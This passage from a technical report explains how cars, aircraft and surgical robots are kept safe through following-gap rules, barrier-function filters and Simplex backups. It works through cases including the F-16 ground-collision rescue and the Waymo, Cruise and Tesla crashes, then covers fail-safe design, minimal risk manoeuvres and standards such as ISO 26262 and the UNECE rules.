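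Take two cars travelling at 70 mph, with *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 m/s².

| Part of the gap | Machine, ρ = 0.2 s | Person, ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed during the response | 6 m | 47 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0 m | 2 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 84 m | 98 m |
| Minus front car's braking distance | −61 m | −61 m |
| **Safe gap** | **29 m** | **86 m** |

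If the gap to the car in front becomes too short, the car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will not hit the one in front, if their assumptions hold.

If a car follows at 29 metres because its computer reacts in 0.2 seconds, its driver cannot brake in time if the car ahead brakes hard and the computer fails to respond. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to be 57 metres further back. A Level 2 car that relies on its driver as a safeguard should therefore keep the gap a human driver needs, even if its automatic braking needs less.

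The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If it can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 12 metres sooner, and a car following at 29 metres could hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but even the machine would then need a gap of 90 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that such caution would prevent normal traffic, and argued that regulators should set the values.

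*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal check of the model, treats two cars heading towards each other as sharing responsibility for avoiding a collision. The safe gap is then the sum of their stopping distances, so each driver depends on the other to brake.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function makes the machine's freedom shrink gradually as it nears danger. The designer chooses a measure *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the machine and its surroundings, so that *h* is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every command must meet:

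**dh/dt ≥ −α(h)**

The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. This means *h* is allowed to fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at all at the boundary, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Suppose *h* is the distance in millimetres between a surgical instrument and a blood vessel, and *α*(*h*) = 2*h*. The instrument may approach at up to 20 millimetres per second when it is 10 millimetres away, but at only 4 when it is 2 millimetres away. These limits assume that the arm responds instantly. The arm in the rabbit experiments, which had about 0.29 seconds of lag, would slightly overshoot the boundary at this setting. Reducing the factor from 2 to 1 would nearly eliminate the overshoot but slow the approach.

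A filter sits between the main controller and the motors. It passes on any command that meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. For a car following another, Ames and colleagues used *h* = *D* − *τv*, where *D* is the gap, *v* is the following car's speed and *τ* is the minimum time gap. The table assumes a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, with *τ* = 2 seconds and *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*. The main controller repeatedly commands an acceleration of 1 m/s².

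| Gap | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 40 m | 7.5 m/s² | Accelerate at 1 m/s², as requested |
| 70 m | 10 m | 0 | Hold speed |
| 64 m | 4 m | −1.5 m/s² | Brake gently |
| 60 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | Brake more firmly |

The condition is useful only if the brakes can provide the deceleration it requires. If the car ahead were stationary at 60 metres, the filter would require braking at 15 m/s², about twice what a hard stop achieves. The car would need 64 metres to stop, so it would crash even though *h* had not been negative. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy in which the designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and sets *h* to the smallest margin the car would have during that manoeuvre if it began now. For a stationary obstacle, *h* becomes the gap minus the braking distance.

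A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which the filtered system comes to an unwanted standstill or repeats the same loop forever. A robot might stop in front of an obstacle because every small movement towards its goal also brings it closer to the obstacle. How often a filter intervenes depends on both its design and the size of the safe region, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

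### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex arrangement pairs a complex main controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple backup that they can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches the machine and a switch that hands control to the backup when danger is near. The main controller can also be a person.

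The switch to the backup has to happen while the backup can still recover. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash. At every step, the monitor therefore checks whether the backup could still succeed after the next command.

A car approaching a wall at 25 m/s has a backup that brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 44.6 metres to stop it. A monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2.5 metres between checks.

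1. At 50 metres, the next step would bring the car to 47.5 metres. The backup could still stop it, so the main controller stays in charge.
2. At 47.5 metres, the next step leads to 45 metres, which is still enough.
3. At 45 metres, the next step leads to 42.5 metres, which is too close. The backup takes over and stops the car about 0.4 metres from the wall.

Engineers can replace the main controller without verifying everything again, because safety does not depend on that controller. But switching to the backup is abrupt. Passengers would feel full braking, and control could switch back and forth between the two controllers near the boundary. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in charge until the danger has clearly passed.

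All three methods guarantee safety only if certain things about the sensors and other road users are true.

| Method | What the sensors must provide | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The gap and both cars' speeds | They brake and accelerate within chosen limits |
| Control barrier function | The machine's state, and an accurate model of how it responds | Their motion is known or stays within a limit |
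| Simplex | Enough information to predict the backup's path | They do not block that path |

Designers can add margins for small measurement errors, but a margin does not help when the sensors miss an obstacle. The backup also needs a safe state to reach. For an isolated car, that can mean stopping, but stopping in a motorway lane may create a new hazard.

### An automatic rescue in a fighter aircraft

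A rare recorded case of an automatic system taking over from a person who could not act comes from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

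The instructor had noticed the danger and chosen the right response, but he could act only through a pilot who could not hear him. The automatic system did not need a person to respond. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map and starts the recovery when that path would come too close to the ground. This is a Simplex arrangement with a pilot as the main controller.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this order was critical to pilots accepting the system. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they felt they had to. The designers then set the system to act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An aware pilot would already have pulled up by then, so if the pilot has not acted, something is probably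 wrong.

Pilots can also interrupt the manoeuvre, reduce the safety margin for low flying or switch the system off. One pilot warned that a single needless pull-up would probably make other pilots turn it off. The system's reported reliability of 98% helped build trust among test pilots. One rescue cannot show how many crashes the system prevents overall. The ground is also easier to avoid than traffic because it is mapped and does not move.

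### A child in the road in Santa Monica

Children move unpredictably, and parked cars can hide them until the last moment. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran into a street near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, from between two stopped vehicles. A driverless Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that gives no impact speed.

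Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo said that, according to its own "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If a computer and an alert person both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the person starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later, which is a plausible delay. Remote staff could not have helped in time, though an agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision.

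The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have approached at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The limit was 25 mph where the car hit the child, but it had been 15 mph until about 40 feet earlier. By Waymo's figures, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just before reaching her. The calculation leaves out how the child's position would have changed, but it suggests that approaching 2 mph slower could have mattered as much as the computer's fast reaction.

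NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the nearby school and children. It also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. Even if Waymo's model is right about reaction time, the car may still have been driving without enough caution. As with the safe following distance, protecting people depends first on driving slowly enough to stop in the space available.

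### Can a car be safe with nobody supervising it from inside?

One collision cannot show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Their rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91% lower.

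The comparison was difficult because companies must report even trivial incidents involving automated cars, while state databases contain only police-recorded crashes involving human drivers. The researchers therefore read descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Across all Level 4 vehicles, they classified 22% of the crashes as "reportable" or "maybe reportable".

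Those judgements could be wrong in either direction. The method may also be unfair to Waymo, because people do not report every crash they should. But the regional mileage totals may include a different mix of roads and conditions from those Waymo's cars drove in, and Waymo supplied part of the mileage data. It is also hard to infer much about deaths from a rate that covers all reportable crashes, because deaths are much rarer.

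The result is still strong evidence that a car can be safe without a supervisor on board, at least in the places Waymo operates. It does not show that removing the supervisor made the cars safer, because they were compared with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars carrying safety drivers. Teoh and colleagues limited their findings to the vehicles they studied, so the result does not extend to other companies' cars. They also warned that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

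### The price of a false alarm

Emergencies are so rare that even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles and brakes needlessly once every 10,000. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience a false alarm about every ten months but a real emergency only about every eight years, and might conclude that the system does not work.

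Tesla owners complained about unexpected braking for years, and NHTSA (2026) closed an investigation into it on 29 June. In a typical incident, a car using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars but identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed its software.

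The problem was separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking, and the agency did not rule out a defect. The lack of collisions is reassuring, but the cars slowed without stopping, and a needless full stop on a motorway would give the driver behind far less time to react. Driverless cars that often braked for nothing would probably be hit from behind more often, but in the IIHS study Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by people.

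Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up stopping distance. At 45 mph, a car has to start braking hard about 1.4 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver can still swerve around the obstacle until about 0.9 seconds before impact, so a designer might delay automatic braking until then to avoid interfering. If the driver doesn't swerve, that half-second delay means the car hits the obstacle at about 27 mph instead of stopping in time.

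How readily a machine should act without waiting for a person depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Lift doors can reopen at the slightest sign of a passenger because a needless delay does little harm. A surgical robot can often pause safely near a blood vessel, but not if its instrument is holding a bleeding vessel shut and the automatic response would release the vessel.

Waiting for a person is safest when the machine still takes full action before recovery becomes impossible. The F-16 system gives an alert pilot as long as possible to pull up. If the pilot does not, it carries out the whole manoeuvre while the aircraft can still clear the ground. But Uber's test car in Tempe held back hard braking until it was too late to stop.

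## What should the machine do when nobody responds?

Automatic protection handles hazards in the machine's path. If the machine itself fails, or a driver ignores a takeover request, the machine must put itself in a state where it can safely wait for people. For a car, that usually means stopping, while the safe state for a surgical robot depends on what its instruments are doing.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

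A fail-safe machine moves to a safe state when something breaks. On many lorries, for example, springs press the parking brakes on and air pressure holds them off, so the brakes come on if the air leaks out.

Switching a machine off works only if that puts it in a safe state immediately. If a car loses its steering motor at 70 mph, switching it off would leave it moving fast with nobody steering. A fail-operational machine keeps enough function after a failure to reach a safe state, usually because a second component takes over.

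The second component helps only if the same event does not disable both. Suppose each of two brake controllers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that the second fails during a 20-second stop is about one in 1.8 million. But if both controllers draw power from one battery, a battery fault can disable both. The backup may also have broken earlier without anyone noticing. If the car tests the backup only every 1,000 hours, there is about a 5% chance that it is already broken when the car needs it.

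Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, ranked its cars' failures by how much driving ability remained. The ranking appears in a report that the engineering firm Exponent wrote and Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs service | Keeps working until the end of the day |
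| 2 | Part of a safety system, with driving ability intact | Can finish its trip under stricter limits, then returns to base |
| 3 | Something that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Uses the secondary system to slow gradually and steer clear of places like junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

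The cars with the worst failures stop in the most exposed places, because they can no longer drive anywhere better.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, sets a deadline for handling a fault. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The design must satisfy:

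**time to detect the fault + time to react < fault-tolerant time interval**

The reaction to a fault must end in a safe state or in a temporary mode from which the car can reach one. The time limit starts when the fault occurs, even if nobody could notice it yet.

Suppose a car is driving round a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre at 70 mph when its steering motor fails and the wheels straighten. The car drifts out of its lane with a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, or about 0.98 m/s². If its side is 0.9 metres from the lane marking when the motor fails, it crosses the marking after about 1.4 seconds. If we treat that crossing as the hazardous event, a backup could respond as follows.

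| Stage | Duration | Time since the fault | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 cm |
| Switch to the backup steering | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 4 cm |
| Stop the outward drift | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 9 cm |
| Brake to a stop in the lane at 4 m/s² | 7.8 s | 8.4 s | No further drift |

The first three stages fit within the 1.4 seconds. The last one can take longer because the backup has control by then, but it must keep working until the car stops. If a driver took 2.72 seconds to respond, the experimental average, the car would drift about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

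Slow detection can make the fault unrecoverable even if the switch happens before the car reaches the marking. If detection and switching took 1.2 seconds, the car would be 0.2 metres from the marking and moving towards it at 1.2 metres per second. The backup would have to steer inwards very sharply to keep the car in the lane. Driving more slowly helps, since at half the speed on this bend the car would take twice as long, 2.7 seconds, to reach the marking after the fault.

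### From an unanswered request to a standstill

The manoeuvre that takes a car to a minimal risk condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets out a framework for it and lists three kinds of trigger: a failure, the risk of leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a Level 3 driver who does not take over. Suppose a Level 3 car is in the middle lane of a motorway, and its driver has not answered within the time allowed. A typical manoeuvre would go like this:

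1. The car checks which brakes, steering, sensors and power supplies still work and selects the safest stop they allow.
2. It turns on its hazard lights and keeps warning the driver, who can still take over.
3. It slows down, staying in its lane or moving towards the shoulder. Its collision-avoidance system keeps running separately.
4. If the shoulder is blocked or something else fails, it changes to a simpler stop.
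5. Once stationary, it applies the parking brake and waits for help.

The aim is to stop as safely as possible, not as quickly as possible. The car may break traffic rules to do this, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has started, ISO does not allow the system to return to normal driving by itself.

The simplest version is a straight stop, in which the car brakes without following the lane. More complex stops require more of the car's equipment to keep working after the failure. The table lists the minimum equipment needed for each stop, inferred from the car's movements.

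| Where the car stops | Brakes | Steering | Power | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | A backup that can stop the car stably | None, if the road is straight | About 8 s | Enough to detect obstacles ahead |
| In its lane | The same | A backup that can follow the lane | About 8 s | Lane position and obstacles ahead |
| On the shoulder | A backup with fine speed control | A backup that can change lanes | About 26 s | The above, plus traffic beside and behind |
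| Off the road | A backup for normal driving | A backup for junctions and parking | 90 s or more, including for the drive motor | Nearly the full set, plus a map |

A car travelling at 70 mph takes about 8 seconds to stop in its lane if it brakes at 4 m/s². To stop on the shoulder from the middle lane, it might need two 5-second sideways moves and then 16 seconds of gentler braking. Reaching an exit 2 kilometres away takes about 90 seconds at 50 mph.

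The best choice also depends on the road and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's standards body, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately.

The ISO framework does not cover how the car detects a failure, how it decides to start the manoeuvre, or how robust its hardware must be. A car could therefore perform well in the standard's stopping tests and still lack a backup for an important part. If the automated driving system fails completely, a separate vehicle function has to bring the car to a controlled stop.

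### What the 2026 UN rules require

According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the new UN rules, the rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under the proposal, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in a lane, on a shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot.

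That guidance is still a draft. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date.

A June 2026 amendment to the global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires manufacturers to describe how a feature responds to failures, but the rules do not list which components need a backup. The response can include redundancy, a mix of designs unlikely to share a flaw, or switching off some automated functions. An annex also limits deceleration during the fallback, and an earlier proposal from May set the limit at 4 m/s².

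According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), regulators will judge these designs mainly by the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in use, and less by pass-or-fail tests. Engineers can therefore choose a way of stopping that suits the road, but an authority has to decide for itself whether, for example, one steering motor is enough.

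Where the vehicle should stop is also unsettled. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argued that features with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. During drafting, experts recommended omitting an explanation of how the two types might differ because they had not fully explored the question.

The reporting rules have a related gap. A manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a comment by SAE, the text does not require a report when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place or has conflicts with other traffic on the way. The text also does not define an unsafe place. Regulators may therefore learn little about stops that nearly cause a crash.

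### The Cruise car that stopped and then pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco made an emergency stop, then moved again and dragged a woman along the road. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane had hit her as she crossed against the signal and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. This timeline comes from the Exponent report and Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

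| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
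| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | It registers a fault because its wheels are turning unevenly |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

In the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because her body interfered with a wheel, which triggered the fault response. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

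Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The collision system inferred the point of impact from the tracks of nearby objects. The car's lidar had little of the pedestrian in view just before impact, so the system wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error it did not treat its position as a valid place to stop.

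Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so backup brakes and steering would not have helped. The car carried out the manoeuvre it had selected, but it selected the wrong one because its model of the scene was wrong.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Koopman points to a calculation in the same report showing that the car would not have hit her if it had braked the moment she entered the lane. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 4.8 metres to stop, so the brakes had to take hold within about 0.2 seconds. A computer might have managed that, but a person could not have unless they had started to slow down when the Nissan hit her.

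The dragging was easier to prevent. The car stood still for only 0.05 seconds, far too short a time for anyone to intervene. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, and if the car had waited for them, they would have had a good chance of seeing the pedestrian, because a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

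Koopman recommended that a car not move after a crash until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. He acknowledged that stranded Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic, which is a reason to design cars to move. On a 25 mph city street, a short wait would usually do little harm. The car must also stay still for as long as people need it to. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency workers asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

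### Two Teslas that stood still in live lanes

A stationary car on a fast road may be in serious danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025 in which a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a live freeway lane. The news site Electrek had matched the crashes to reports Tesla filed with the US regulator.

In Seminole County, Florida, at about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a lorry clipped a Tesla in the centre lane and pushed it into a second lorry. In Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup struck the back of another Tesla. Both Tesla drivers died.

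Tesla's reports record a speed of 0 mph and list driver assistance as verified engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes that status as engagement within 30 seconds of impact, so the system may not have been active at the moment of the crash. Tesla redacted the crash narratives, the software versions and the field describing where the system was meant to operate. Florida troopers could not explain why the first car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*.

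The public records do not show that driver assistance stopped either car. The system could have braked for something that was not there, or stopped because the driver was not responding, as many Level 2 systems can. A driver could also have braked, or the car could have broken down. These causes would need different remedies, but the redactions prevent outsiders from telling them apart.

A car that stops in a live lane, for whatever reason, limits how long the drivers behind it have to respond. By the rule used for the San Antonio crash, a lorry driver at 65 mph would notice that they were closing on a stationary Model 3 when it was about 134 metres, or 4.6 seconds, away. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes the distance the lorry would cover in 2.9 seconds at 65 mph, which leaves the driver 1.7 seconds to respond. Hazard lights can warn drivers earlier, but the car is still in the lane. Backup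 steering and sensors that can get a car to the shoulder therefore matter more on a motorway than on a city street.

### Safe states for a surgical robot

A surgical robot's safest response to a failure can change from one minute to the next. It may be to freeze, to release what the robot is holding or to withdraw the instrument.

| Response | Instrument idle | Instrument holding tissue | Instrument pressing on a bleeding vessel |
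|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Usually safest | Keeps the tissue in place, but may tear it if the patient moves | Usually safest, because it maintains the pressure |
| Release | Little effect | Frees the tissue, but may drop an organ or a needle | Restarts the bleeding |
| Withdraw | Safe if the path out is clear | Tears the tissue unless the jaws open first | Restarts the bleeding and removes the instrument that could stop it |

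Freezing can be harmful. Suppose an instrument grips tissue that resists with 0.5 newtons for every millimetre it stretches. If breathing moves the tissue 10 millimetres, a rigid arm adds 5 newtons of pull. An arm that yields above 2 newtons would be gentler, but this response is fail-operational because it needs power, working motors and a reliable estimate of force. In eye surgery, withdrawing the tool straight out may be better than freezing if the patient's head moves, because the eye could press against a stationary tool.

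The robot can handle each of its functions differently. It can immediately switch off cutting current or a water jet, stop the arm and keep the jaws closed. Switching off the current is nearly always right, even when opening the jaws would be dangerous.

Loss of power makes these choices harder, because an electric motor without current cannot hold a load. Spring-loaded brakes that need electricity to stay open will lock a robot arm when the power fails. The Raven II, a surgical robot for research, has brakes of this kind. Its control computer sends a repeating signal to a separate safety controller, which cuts power to the motors and lets the brakes close if the signal stops.

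Locked brakes hold the arm in position, but they do not guarantee that the jaws keep the right grip. The da Vinci robots have a backup battery at the patient's side, and their manuals distinguish faults that staff can clear from faults that require a restart. In the Japanese hysterectomy described earlier, the team still needed a release kit to open an instrument's jaws after the robot shut down.

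General standards set conditions for these functions but let the manufacturer define the safe state. IEC 60601-1, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires that losing and regaining power create no hazard beyond the interruption of the equipment's function. If a surgical robot is holding a blood vessel shut, that interruption could itself be dangerous. A companion standard, IEC 80601-2-77, covers robotic surgical equipment.

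IEC 60601-1 requires that an emergency stop not create a further mechanical hazard, and that the operator be close enough and react quickly enough for the stop to prevent harm.

Standards for industrial machinery allow two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately, and the other uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. A third kind of stop leaves the power on afterwards. It does not qualify as an emergency stop in a factory, where workers may need to reach into the machine, but a patient may need it if a surgical robot has to maintain pressure on a blood vessel until a surgeon can take over.
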